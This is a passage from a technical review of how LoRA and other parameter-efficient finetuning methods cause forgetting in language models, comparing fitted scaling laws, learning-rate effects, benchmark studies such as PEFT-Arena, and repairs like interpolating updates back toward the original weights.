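Here ŷ is the token the original model predicts at each position, and p′(ŷ) is the probability the finetuned model gives to that token. L_f does not depend on the actual next token. If L_f is 0.7, the finetuned model typically gives ŷ a probability of about 0.5, and if L_f is 0.9, about 0.4.

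Kalajdzievski's case for this metric rests partly on a test with ARC-Challenge. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, accuracy had dropped only from 54.1% to 52.0%, which looks like almost no forgetting. But the finetuned model chose the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions, a much larger change than the drop in accuracy suggests. Kalajdzievski says the two models succeed or fail on different questions in the other 32.8% of cases, but this overstates the difference, because some of the changes may be from one wrong answer to another. Given the 2.1-point drop in accuracy, at most about 17% of the questions can have gone from right to wrong, and at most about 15% from wrong to right.

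The metric is also a single score on encyclopedia text, so it can't identify which abilities have declined. At rank 8, training on news lowered ARC accuracy substantially, while training on OpenOrca barely lowered it. But training on OpenOrca reduced refusals more. Out of 50 harmful requests, the original model refused 32, the news model 24 and the OpenOrca model 16. Neither finetuned model refused any request that the original had complied with. The sample is small, and Kalajdzievski read the answers by hand.

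### A straight line between learning and forgetting

Kalajdzievski's main finding is that forgetting rises in a nearly straight line as the finetuning loss falls:

- OpenOrca: L_f = −1.7334 × L_ft + 2.0481
- News: L_f = −1.0615 × L_ft + 3.1285

L_ft is the finetuning loss, the model's average loss on the finetuning data. If it falls by 0.1, forgetting rises by about 0.17 on OpenOrca and 0.11 on news. For OpenOrca at rank 8, the loss falls by slightly less than 0.1 between step 50 and step 260.

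The lines account for most of the variation in forgetting, with an R² of 0.945 on OpenOrca and 0.974 on news (1 would be a perfect fit). The results for all six ranks lie close to the same line. With a higher rank, the model moves further along it in the same number of steps, so it learns more and forgets more.

### Forgetting by rank and number of steps

The other formula predicts forgetting without the finetuning loss. Collecting some of Kalajdzievski's constants into F and k, it is:

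L_f = F − k × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

P is the number of trained parameters. N here counts update steps, not training examples. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data, and for OpenOrca they are:

- F = 0.986, the level that forgetting approaches as P and N grow
- k = 0.00347, which scales the remaining distance to F
- a = 388,000 and α = 0.0351, which control the effect of P
- b = 23.64 and β = 0.1468, which control the effect of N
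- ρ = 7.6885, which controls how the two effects combine

This is a shifted power law. As P or N increases, the bracket shrinks and L_f climbs towards F, more and more slowly.

At rank 8, P is about 20.0 million. (Kalajdzievski's appendix gives 640 million, which is the figure for rank 256.) After 100 steps, (a/P)^α is 0.871 and (b/N)^β is 0.809. Their sum is 1.680, which raised to the power ρ is 54.0. Multiplying by k gives 0.187, so forgetting is 0.986 − 0.187, or about 0.80.

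The table repeats the calculation for other step counts and for rank 256. The finetuning losses come from a separate formula of the same type.

| Steps | Examples seen | Rank 8: finetuning loss | Rank 8: forgetting | Rank 256: finetuning loss | Rank 256: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,600 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 6,400 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

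Rank has a weak effect on forgetting. A rank-8 adapter has 97% fewer trained parameters than a rank-256 adapter, but it reaches the same level of forgetting after a little over twice as many steps. Starting from rank 8 and 100 steps, doubling the steps closes 31% of the remaining distance to F, while doubling the rank closes only 9%.

On news, the same calculation for rank 8 gives about 0.85, 0.91 and 0.96. These figures can be compared with the OpenOrca ones because both runs start from the same model and use the same encyclopedia text. So the model forgot more in the news run at each step count, even though the line for news is less steep.

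The formula only works within the range of the data. Kalajdzievski left out the first 50 steps as a warm-up, and at one step the formula gives forgetting of about −2.5, which is impossible for a cross-entropy. So we can't use it to estimate the unaltered model's score, which is above zero, or to work out how much of the 0.71 at step 50 is forgetting. Extrapolating to longer training is also risky, because the formula's ceiling is an estimate from runs of 260 steps. At rank 8, the formula gives 0.95 after 2,600 steps, which is close to that ceiling.

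### Can early stopping or a lower rank avoid forgetting?

Lowering the rank and stopping early both reduce forgetting, but they end up at about the same place on the line. In the table, rank 8 after 100 steps and rank 256 after 50 steps have nearly the same finetuning loss (0.72 and 0.71) and nearly the same forgetting (0.80 and 0.81). Kalajdzievski is best read as claiming that these choices reduce forgetting only by reducing learning.

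The linear relationship between finetuning loss and forgetting doesn't hold for every finetuning method. In an appendix, Kalajdzievski finetunes on OpenOrca using full finetuning, LoRA on attention alone, LoRA at much higher ranks, training of only the top three layers, and IA3, which learns to rescale activations. Full finetuning and the LoRA variants land near the line, but IA3 and the three-layer version forget more than their loss would suggest. Across the whole group, the line's R² is only 0.185, while the formula in P and N has an R² of 0.871.

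Lower learning rates can lead to less forgetting than the fitted law predicts. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) finetuned four models of about a billion parameters each on a dataset of conversations and compared them at equal training loss. The models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, so forgetting does not depend on finetuning loss alone.

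Rofin and colleagues have a plausible explanation. They measured how far the model's activations rotated away from those of the original. Within a single step, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but the improvement in loss grew more slowly. A model that reaches a given loss in large steps has therefore drifted further from the original than one that reaches it in small steps.

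Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Forgetting in Language Models*, using tiny models of 6 million parameters. They pretrained the models on English to a fixed loss, then finetuned them on Spanish to another fixed loss. Lower learning rates in finetuning led to less forgetting of English, with diminishing returns, and the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the learning rate.

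Neither of these learning-rate comparisons tested LoRA, and Joshi and colleagues list low-rank finetuning as an open question. The only direct evidence for LoRA is Shuttleworth's learning-rate test on RoBERTa, a much smaller model. Its result agrees with the others, so Kalajdzievski's line probably describes one set of optimiser settings rather than a limit on finetuning in general.

Early stopping looks less promising than a lower learning rate. Joshi and colleagues note that in their worst runs the damage began early in training, so training for fewer epochs would not have prevented it. They also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require general benchmarks, but the finetuning loss didn't noticeably differ between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. *RL's Razor* (2025) proposes a better predictor, the KL divergence between the finetuned and original models on the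 new task. In a small image-classification experiment, the relationship between this divergence and forgetting followed the same curve for supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. The predictor is similar to Kalajdzievski's metric, but it is measured on the finetuning task instead of on text the model might forget.

Other findings on how rank affects forgetting are mixed. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports more forgetting at higher rank. In the simplified mathematical model of *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026), raising the rank initially improves learning of the second task but increases forgetting of the first. Once the rank exceeds the number of independent features in the second task, raising it further adds little learning but still increases forgetting. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*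 (2026) found nearly identical forgetting from rank 1 to rank 32 when the tasks relied on almost unrelated directions in the weights, though this held only approximately on real benchmarks.

### More examples or more steps?

Every step in Kalajdzievski's runs uses 32 new examples, so the law for N steps is also a law for 32N examples. The news data may be an exception. Kalajdzievski describes it as the text of 100 articles, and each article would have to yield 83 examples to fill the run without repeats. Either the examples are short fragments or some of the text was repeated.

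The learning-rate experiments partly separate the effect of more training steps from that of more distinct examples. In Marek's runs, the models that took the most steps forgot the least, because each step was smaller. Joshi and colleagues always trained for two epochs, so a smaller batch size meant more steps on the same examples. Below the learning rate at which forgetting became catastrophic, the extra steps produced equal or better learning with no apparent increase in forgetting. The number of steps therefore predicts little unless the learning rate and batch size stay fixed, as they do along each of Kalajdzievski's curves. None of these experiments varies the number of distinct examples while holding the number and size of steps constant.

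The constants also apply to only one base model, so anyone using another would have to fit the law again. Rofin and colleagues applied the same finetuning recipe to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and the later copies forgot more at high finetuning learning rates. With SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting jumped at the point where its developers began lowering the pretraining learning rate. Marek and colleagues found that a small model pretrained on more text had less spare capacity and forgot more English while learning Spanish. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fits a law across six domains with pretraining data mixed in, but only for full finetuning.

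### When an adapter runs out of capacity

Kalajdzievski's runs are short, but Thinking Machines trained with LoRA for much longer, on two large datasets of instructions and reasoning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch at ranks from 1 to 512, tried a range of learning rates for each, and recorded the lowest loss across those rates at each step. They measured only learning, so any conclusion about forgetting from their results is an inference.

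With full finetuning and high-rank LoRA, the loss fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of training lowered it by about the same amount. Low-rank adapters followed this line at first, then improved more slowly, with the lowest ranks slowing soonest. Thinking Machines attribute this to the adapters' limited capacity, with learning slowing as they fill up.

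A rough calculation suggests when this might happen. Neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, according to earlier research cited by Thinking Machines, and memorising ordinary training text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so it could store about 6 million tokens. This estimate is cautious because useful learning should need less storage than full memorisation.

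Baseten, a company that sells AI infrastructure, found the same pattern in *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) when it trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes. By 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 had fallen behind full finetuning, while rank 8 and above kept up. Baseten suggests that capacity grows in proportion to rank, but its own training losses fit this poorly. The loss began to level off at around 5,000 examples for rank 1 and around 10,000 for rank 4, but if capacity were proportional to rank, rank 4 would have reached that point at 20,000.

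Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured capacity more directly in *How LoRA Remembers?* by training adapters to reproduce texts word for word. The improvement in loss followed a power law, increasing with rank and decreasing with text length. Even when the average loss was low, there could still be a few tokens that the model had not learned, and one such token often made the rest of the recitation go wrong.

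Capacity is unlikely to explain the effect of rank in Kalajdzievski's law. Each run processed at most 4.3 million tokens, and even the rank-8 adapter had 20 million parameters, enough to store about 40 million bits. A more likely explanation for part of the effect is that higher ranks took larger steps. Thinking Machines found that with the usual scaling factor of α/r, the learning curves for different ranks were almost identical early in training. Kalajdzievski multiplies BA by 1/√r instead, to stop high ranks from learning too slowly. By Thinking Machines' reasoning, if both ranks used the same learning rate, the first update at rank 256 would then be √32 (nearly six) times as large as at rank 8.

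If Kalajdzievski's line also held over longer runs, forgetting would keep rising with each doubling of the data, then slow down once the adapter was full. This is an inference from two separate sets of experiments. Biderman's rank-16 mathematics model, which learned little and forgot little, is consistent with it. But training can keep changing A and B after the loss has stopped falling, so the model could continue to forget even after the adapter is full.

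Thinking Machines also found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full finetuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under 100 steps or so. This matters for comparisons that use the same rate for both methods, as Marek and colleagues did when they finetuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text at a rate of 10⁻⁵. LoRA learned less than full finetuning but forgot more. The low rate may explain the weak learning, but it makes the extra forgetting more surprising. An adapter that learns little therefore doesn't necessarily forget little.

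In Thinking Machines' tests, LoRA on the MLP layers alone learned about as well as LoRA on all layers. Attention-only adapters learn less well, which may also make them forget less. In Kalajdzievski's appendix, a rank-64 attention-only adapter forgot about as much as the fitted line predicts from its finetuning loss, though a single run is weak evidence.

### A theory of why larger updates do more damage

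In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026) treat the tokens of a text mathematically as particles. Each token's vector is its particle's position, and the layers of the model are moments in time. "Mean-field" means that each particle responds to the combined effect of all the particles. Attention pulls the particles together into clusters. A LoRA update changes this pull, which can move the clusters, and Koubbi and colleagues use the distance the clusters move as a stand-in for forgetting.

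In the simplest case, all the particles gather along u₁, the direction that the value matrix V stretches most. After a symmetric update they gather along a new direction ũ₁, and up to a constant factor the shift is at most:

‖u₁ − ũ₁‖ ≲ (2‖b‖ + ‖E‖) / (λ₁ − λ₂ + a)

λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of V's strongest and second-strongest directions. The update has three parts: a is how much it strengthens u₁, b is how much it turns u₁ towards other directions, and E is what it does among those other directions. The bound applies while the bottom of the fraction is larger than the top. Larger values of b and E allow a larger shift, and so does a small gap between λ₁ and λ₂, because a direction that barely dominates is easy to displace.

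After a small update, the particles can stay near their original clusters for many layers before they diverge. Koubbi and colleagues looked for this in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, finetuned with LoRA. At the start of training, the activations stayed within 20% of the original model's until about layer 28. By the end, they passed that threshold at around layer 16.

Koubbi and colleagues also added random low-rank matrices to the same model. The loss on general text depended on the overall size of these matrices and not on their rank, as the theory predicts. With trained adapters, the loss depended on both size and rank, which the theory doesn't fully capture. They suggest that training, unlike random noise, pushes the updates towards directions the model depends on. In their measurements, the trained updates overlapped with the main direction of the value matrices more than random ones would.

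The theory covers a simplified model with a single attention head, identical in every layer, and no MLP, which is where LoRA seems to do most of its learning. It also doesn't describe how training produces the update. Joshi and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that the size of the update alone determines forgetting. They tracked several measures of how far the weights moved during full finetuning, and none clearly separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from the rest.

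## Which parameter-efficient methods retain most at a fixed training set size

Two studies from 2026 ranked several parameter-efficient methods differently. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that orthogonal finetuning (OFT) best balanced learning and retention, while *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) found that plain LoRA usually forgot the least. Neither main comparison varies the number of training examples, so these comparisons can't show how forgetting grows with more data.

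### How the methods differ

In this list, the strongest and weakest pieces of a weight matrix W are the parts of its singular value decomposition with the largest and smallest singular values.

- LoRA adds the low-rank product BA to the frozen matrix.
- DoRA treats each row of the matrix as a length and a direction. A LoRA update changes the directions, and DoRA learns the lengths separately.
- PiSSA has the same form as LoRA, but A and B start as the strongest pieces of W, so training edits the part of the matrix with the most influence.
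- MiLoRA starts from the weakest pieces instead. Both PiSSA and MiLoRA subtract the starting product from the frozen matrix, so the model initially behaves as before.
- OFT multiplies instead of adding: W' = WR. R is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, as a rotation does, so W keeps its singular values. R is made of square blocks, and larger blocks mean more trained parameters.
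- VeRA freezes a pair of random matrices that the layers share, and trains only short vectors that scale them.
- IA3 leaves the weight matrices alone and rescales some of the activations.

### PEFT-Arena: one learning rate for every method

Huang and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. They used 50,000 worked solutions for mathematics and 23,000 examples for medicine. Training made four passes over the data in batches of 256, which took about 780 steps for mathematics and 360 for medicine.

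The mathematics score is an average over three sets of competition-style problems (MATH-500, AMC23 and AIME24), and the medical score covers several sets of medical questions. The general ability score is the average of scores on IFEval (following explicit instructions), Natural Questions (factual knowledge) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning).

Before finetuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.30% on mathematics and 46.97% in general ability. Training on mathematics changed these scores by the following numbers of percentage points:

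| Method | Trained parameters | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 7.6 billion | +15.33 | −12.74 |
| OFT, block size 16 | 8.5 million | +7.03 | −4.39 |
| OFT, block size 32 | 17.6 million | +11.63 | −2.60 |
| OFT, block size 64 | 35.7 million | +10.93 | −11.00 |
| OFT, block size 128 | 71.9 million | +12.47 | −9.99 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.1 million | +7.03 | −5.31 |
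| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +7.17 | −7.75 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.4 million | +9.57 | −12.06 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.7 million | +10.07 | −8.76 |
| DoRA, rank 8 | 21.6 million | +7.03 | −6.72 |
| MiLoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +7.30 | −9.35 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +9.23 | −22.19 |
| VeRA, rank 256 | 1.4 million | +4.13 | +0.28 |
| IA3 | 1.8 million | −0.17 | −2.26 |

(For VeRA, the paper prints a general gain of 0.38, but its scores differ by 0.28.)

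OFT with block size 32 made about three quarters of full finetuning's gain in mathematics and lost only 2.60 points of general ability. Rank-8 LoRA trained slightly more parameters, but it learned less and lost three times as much. VeRA lost no general ability, but it learned less than either, and in medicine its score on the target task fell by 17.85 points.

OFT has less of an advantage on this task at the other block sizes. With roughly 10 or 40 million trained parameters, it retains only about one point more than LoRA, and at the largest size LoRA retains more. But across the whole study, OFT retained more in 14 of 16 comparisons with LoRA at similar parameter counts, covering two models, two subjects and four sizes.

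Forgetting doesn't rise steadily with LoRA's rank. On Qwen2.5-7B it peaks at rank 16 and then falls, and on Llama the loss after mathematics training is largest at rank 4 (17.23 points) and smallest at rank 16 (15.48). This conflicts with Kalajdzievski's fitted law, in which a higher rank always means more forgetting. Huang and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the irregularity is probably chance. For example, OFT loses 8.4 more points at block size 64 than at 32 while learning slightly less, which is hard to explain otherwise.

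LoRA also did surprisingly badly on Llama. At rank 8, training on mathematics lowered the mathematics score from about 28% to 24%, while OFT with block size 32 raised it to 31%. LoRA has a poor trade-off here because the model forgot without improving at mathematics, but the settings could have been unsuitable for LoRA.

### Lost knowledge or lost answer format?

Some of the measured forgetting may be a failure to answer in the expected format. Huang and colleagues ran six additional general tests, including WinoGrande, where guessing would get about half the questions right. After mathematics training with rank-8 LoRA, Llama scored 12% on WinoGrande. Lost knowledge alone would not put the score so far below chance, so the model probably often failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognise. On MMLU, the same model still scored 58%, about four points below the models trained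 with reinforcement learning.

One possible cause is that the model learned to reason at length and reached the context limit before giving an answer. Training solutions could run to 8,192 tokens, but the general tests used a context length of 1,024 tokens.

On the six extra tests, Llama trained on mathematics with OFT at block size 16 averaged 6.8 points more than with rank-4 LoRA, which has about the same number of parameters. WinoGrande and ARC account for nearly nine tenths of that lead. OFT's advantage may therefore lie mostly in preserving how the model answers multiple-choice questions, and much less in preserving what it knows. That is still useful to developers whose products depend on the multiple-choice format.

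Huang and colleagues also looked for signs of forgetting in the activations. They ran the original and finetuned models on the same general questions, rotated one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining difference. If finetuning had only rotated the activations, no difference would remain, because a rotation preserves how the examples relate to one another. Across 20 finetuned models, the remaining difference correlated with forgetting at 0.71. In one representative part of the network, it averaged 0.13 for OFT, 0.18 for LoRA and 0.44 for PiSSA. PiSSA is such an outlier that it may account for much of the correlation, which falls to 0.57 when calculated from ranks instead of raw values.

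### Reinforcement learning

The results above come from supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Huang and colleagues tried this with a method called GRPO:

| Method | Mathematics | General ability after mathematics | Medicine | General ability after medicine |
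|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | +12.27 | +1.71 | −0.11 | −3.75 |
| OFT, block size 32 | +12.60 | +1.93 | +0.44 | +0.27 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +11.63 | +1.30 | +0.73 | −4.17 |

For mathematics on Qwen2.5-7B, all three methods improved performance on the target task without loss of general ability. LoRA gained 11.63 points (10.80 in an earlier workshop version by Huang and colleagues), compared with 7.17 from supervised finetuning. In the medical experiments, the models learned almost nothing, and two of the three still lost about four points in general ability.

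Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting because the model trains on text it was already likely to write. But the learning rate also differed: it was 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the parameter-efficient methods in supervised finetuning and 10⁻⁵ in reinforcement learning. A rate 20 times lower could reduce forgetting by itself, as the learning-rate experiments in the previous section suggest. Answer format probably matters too, since the Llama models trained this way scored 54% to 57% on WinoGrande.

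Huang and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning runs from 200 to 500 steps, the closest they come to testing the effect of more training. LoRA's average mathematics score on a single attempt rose from 46.93% to 49.23%. They also gave the model 64 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On this measure, LoRA fell from 76.73% to 73.80%, full finetuning from 78.57% to 73.63%, and OFT from 77.23% to 75.77%. With longer training, LoRA became more reliable on the problems it could solve but seems to have lost some of the less obvious ways of solving them. A general benchmark would not have detected this loss because it occurred within the target task.

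### Scaling an update down after training

A developer can also reduce forgetting after training by moving the weights part of the way back to the original model:

W(c) = W + c(W' − W)

Huang and colleagues scale the change that finetuning makes to a weight matrix by a factor c, which they call interpolation. At c = 0 the result is the original matrix, and at c = 1 it is the finetuned one. With LoRA, this means multiplying BA by c. They tried values of c from 0.1 to 0.9, and in the workshop version of their paper they report that many methods did best at around 0.2 to 0.3, where the model kept nearly all of its gain on the target task and recovered much of its general ability.

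OFT needs a different version, because a weighted average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. Huang and colleagues shrink the rotation itself instead. For OFT with block size 32, trained on mathematics, they report these scores:

| Version of the model | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.30 | 46.97 |
| Finetuned | 46.93 | 44.37 |
| Rotation scaled to 0.4 | 48.10 | 47.53 |
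| Each layer scaled to match the least-rotated one | 47.83 | 46.86 |

The scaled-down model is better than the fully finetuned one on both measures. Its lead of 1.17 points in mathematics could be noise, but the recovery in general ability is larger and also appears with other methods and in medicine. Finding a good value of c still requires testing several. Huang and colleagues compared the values on the same benchmarks they report, so the best one probably looks slightly better than it would on new tests. The layer-by-layer version avoids this search. Later layers rotate much more than early ones, so this version evens out the rotation across layers.

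This means a LoRA update can be adjusted without retraining, much like a steering vector. The coefficient c scales a fixed change to the weights, while the steering strength λ scales a fixed change to the activations.

Scaling an update down has a different effect from stopping training early. During training, general ability tended to fall before performance on the target task improved. As the scaling factor c increases from zero, target-task performance tends to improve before general ability drops. An early checkpoint may therefore have much of the loss in general ability but little of the improvement on the target task, consistent with Joshi and colleagues' findings on early stopping.

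### Tuning each method separately

Li and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of either mathematics or code, in a single pass of 625 steps. They tested LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA and two orthogonal methods, OFT and HRA, the second of which builds its matrix from a series of reflections. For every method they tried five learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, with three random seeds at each rate. They chose the rate with the best results on held-out mathematics problems or code, without looking at forgetting.

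They measured forgetting as the increase in average loss on 200 encyclopedia articles. They also finetuned an image generator to draw a particular cat and measured how much its pictures for unrelated requests changed.

The methods learned about equally well. On GSM8K, every Qwen model scored between 82.6% and 83.9%. Forgetting varied far more. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, including 6 of the 8 that used language models (the other four were image generation). When Li and colleagues chose the learning rate using two seeds and measured forgetting on the third, LoRA still had the lowest forgetting in 8 of the 12 settings. DoRA was second by average rank. It often had slightly higher task scores than LoRA but usually forgot a little more.

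These are the learning rates that Li and colleagues selected for mathematics, and the resulting increases in loss. The three sizes correspond to roughly 18, 37 and 75 million trained parameters.

| Model and size | LoRA: rate | LoRA: forgetting | OFT: rate | OFT: forgetting | PiSSA: rate | PiSSA: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, small | 10⁻³ | 0.0237 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0105 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0108 |
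| Qwen, medium | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0020 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0182 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0110 |
| Qwen, large | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0038 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0088 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0108 |
| Llama, small | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0285 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0371 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1084 |
| Llama, medium | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0372 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0740 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1521 |
| Llama, large | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0486 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0366 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0650 |

The small and medium LoRA models on Qwen scored almost the same on GSM8K (83.07% and 83.22%), but the small one forgot about 12 times as much, probably because its learning rate was 100 times higher. Task accuracy differed so little between learning rates that choosing one by accuracy alone was close to arbitrary, but the choice greatly affected retention.

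On Llama, where LoRA uses the same learning rate at all three ranks, forgetting rises steadily from rank 7 to 15 to 30. Forgetting varies much less among the three runs at each rank than it does between ranks. These results fit Kalajdzievski's law better than the uneven results in PEFT-Arena do, and they support the suspicion that chance contributed to that unevenness.

### Why the rankings differ

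Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for all the parameter-efficient methods in supervised finetuning. The same rate can be moderate for one method and far too high for another, so using a shared rate does not guarantee a fair comparison.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared LoRA with nine variants over a wide range of rates. Once they had tuned each method, the best task scores were within 1% to 2% of one another, but the best rate for PiSSA was about a tenth of LoRA's. They relate this to a standard result in optimisation:

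best learning rate ∝ 1/λ_max

λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. If the loss curves sharply, a large step overshoots the minimum. PiSSA starts with a much larger λ_max than LoRA, so it needs smaller steps.

PEFT-Arena's learning rate was therefore probably too high for PiSSA, which would help explain why Llama's mathematics score fell to 0.67% after PiSSA training. It may also have favoured OFT over LoRA on Qwen. In Li and colleagues' experiments, OFT did best at 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, a range that includes PEFT-Arena's rate, while LoRA did best at 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the two larger models. The rates don't transfer exactly between the studies, because PEFT-Arena used batches eight times as large.

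Random variation in single runs is a weaker explanation for OFT's lead than a poorly chosen learning rate for LoRA, which could affect all 16 comparisons. Random variation is unlikely to favour OFT in 14 of them, though it could explain a jump between two block sizes or the exact size of OFT's lead at block size 32.

The learning rate may not explain everything either. On Llama, Li and colleagues selected 3 × 10⁻⁴ for both LoRA and OFT at the two smaller sizes, close to PEFT-Arena's rate, and LoRA caused less forgetting than OFT. Huang's group used a smaller, instruction-tuned Llama model, made four passes over the data instead of one, and trained on long chains of reasoning.

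The groups also measured different things. Huang's general tests require the model to answer in a usable format, while Li's encyclopedia loss only measures how well the model predicts existing text. If OFT mainly protects answer format, it would do well on Huang's tests but show no advantage on Li's. Nobody has yet run both measures on the same tuned models, so it is too early to say whether either method retains more in general.

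The results for PiSSA, however, are consistent across studies. Li and colleagues compared all six methods at the same learning rate and size in 39 language settings, and PiSSA forgot the most in every one. Lowering its learning rate reduced the forgetting, but PiSSA still forgot the most in both coding comparisons and half of the mathematics ones.

### How reliable are published comparisons?

Li and colleagues also checked how papers that introduce new methods support their claims. They started from the methods in Hugging Face's library for parameter-efficient finetuning and found 64 papers with a suitable comparison between trained methods. They looked for four controls, each applied to both the new method and its main competitor:

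| Control | Papers that clearly documented it |
|---|---|
| Repeated training runs, with the variation between them | 9 of 64 |
| Learning rate chosen from at least three candidates on separate validation data | 7 of 64 |
| The candidate learning rates or search range | 13 of 64 |
| Matching data, training length, adapted layers and parameter budget | 25 of 64 |

No paper had a comparison that clearly met all four criteria. In most of the remaining cases the papers were unclear, so some researchers may have taken these steps without reporting them. Li and colleagues used AI to help with the review and checked disagreements against the papers.

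Lee and colleagues surveyed a different set of 64 papers and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate, while only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Many claims that a new variant beats LoRA may therefore reflect a learning rate that suited the variant better. Claims about retention have the same problem, because retention depends on the learning rate at least as much as task performance does.

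### Which part of the weights causes the forgetting

OFT's designers hoped to protect existing knowledge by keeping each matrix's singular values and the angles between its rows. Li and colleagues found that LoRA largely preserves the singular values anyway. For a small random update to an m × n matrix, the typical change in the singular values, as a fraction of the size of the whole update, is:

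1/√max(m, n)

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this is 1/64, or about 1.6%. The measured figure for LoRA on Llama was 2% to 3%. Almost all of the update changes the directions of the pieces rather than their strengths (the singular values). When Li and colleagues restored the original singular values and kept the new directions, task accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points across their 108 language models.

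They then tested which directions matter for forgetting. They ordered the pieces of each matrix from strongest to weakest, divided them into three groups of roughly equal size, and restored the original directions in one group at a time:

W_restored = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ (restored group) + Σ σᵢu'ᵢv'ᵢᵀ (other groups)

Here σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ are the original strengths and directions, and u'ᵢ and v'ᵢ are the finetuned directions. Restoring the strongest group reduced forgetting more than restoring either of the others, on average, for all six methods and in every setting they tested. It removed more than half of the forgetting in 31 of the 36 language settings, going by the average figures. These are the results for the largest Llama models trained on mathematics:

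| Method | Forgetting after training | Share removed by restoring the strongest third | Change in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.049 | 52% | −27.4 points |
| DoRA | 0.051 | 45% | −27.0 points |
| PiSSA | 0.065 | 97% | −71.2 points |
| MiLoRA | 0.094 | 52% | −5.8 points |
| OFT | 0.037 | 93% | −19.0 points |
| HRA | 0.099 | 90% | −11.1 points |

This repair often reduces accuracy too much. LoRA on Llama lost 27 points of mathematics accuracy, more than a third of its score. On the largest Qwen models, LoRA lost only one point and OFT improved slightly, but a medium-sized LoRA model on Qwen lost 50 points. Li and colleagues found no reliable rule for telling when the target task depends on the strongest pieces.

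The drop in accuracy may not always mean lost mathematical skill. PiSSA mostly changes the strongest components of the weight matrices, so restoring them nearly brings back the original model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the restored model scored only about 4% on school-level problems, although the original scored 35% on much harder ones in PEFT-Arena. Much of what finetuning added in this case was probably the expected answer format.

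The effect on forgetting depends on more than the size of the edit. In all 17 settings where restoring the middle or weakest group changed the weights more than restoring the strongest, restoring the strongest still reduced forgetting the most. The strongest group would also include most of the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting in LoRA. But the pattern also holds for the orthogonal methods, so a more general explanation is that the model relies heavily on a matrix's strongest directions to predict ordinary text, and any method that disturbs them makes those predictions worse.

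## LoRA and steering on TruthfulQA as the number of examples grows

The comparisons of LoRA with its variants kept the amount of training data the same. Luo and colleagues varied it for both LoRA and activation steering while trying to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer more truthfully. As the number of examples grew, the model lost general ability with LoRA but stayed stable with their steering method, SKOP. SKOP also made the model more truthful than LoRA did at every training set size.

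In the same paper, ordinary steering vectors damaged general ability more than LoRA did, so this result doesn't show that steering in general does less damage. SKOP avoids most of that damage by correcting one side effect of steering, a shift of attention away from the tokens the model needs.

### How query steering moves attention

Luo and colleagues use query steering, which Torop and colleagues introduced in *DISCO* (2025). In that paper, steering the queries, the values or both gave the best result in 13 of 16 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

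The scores that an attention head computes from the current query q and each token's key k_j are called logits:

s_j = ⟨q, k_j⟩/√d

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key, which is 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Query steering replaces q with q + λr, where r is a mean-difference vector computed from the queries. Expanding the inner product shows that steering changes each logit by

λ⟨r, k_j⟩/√d

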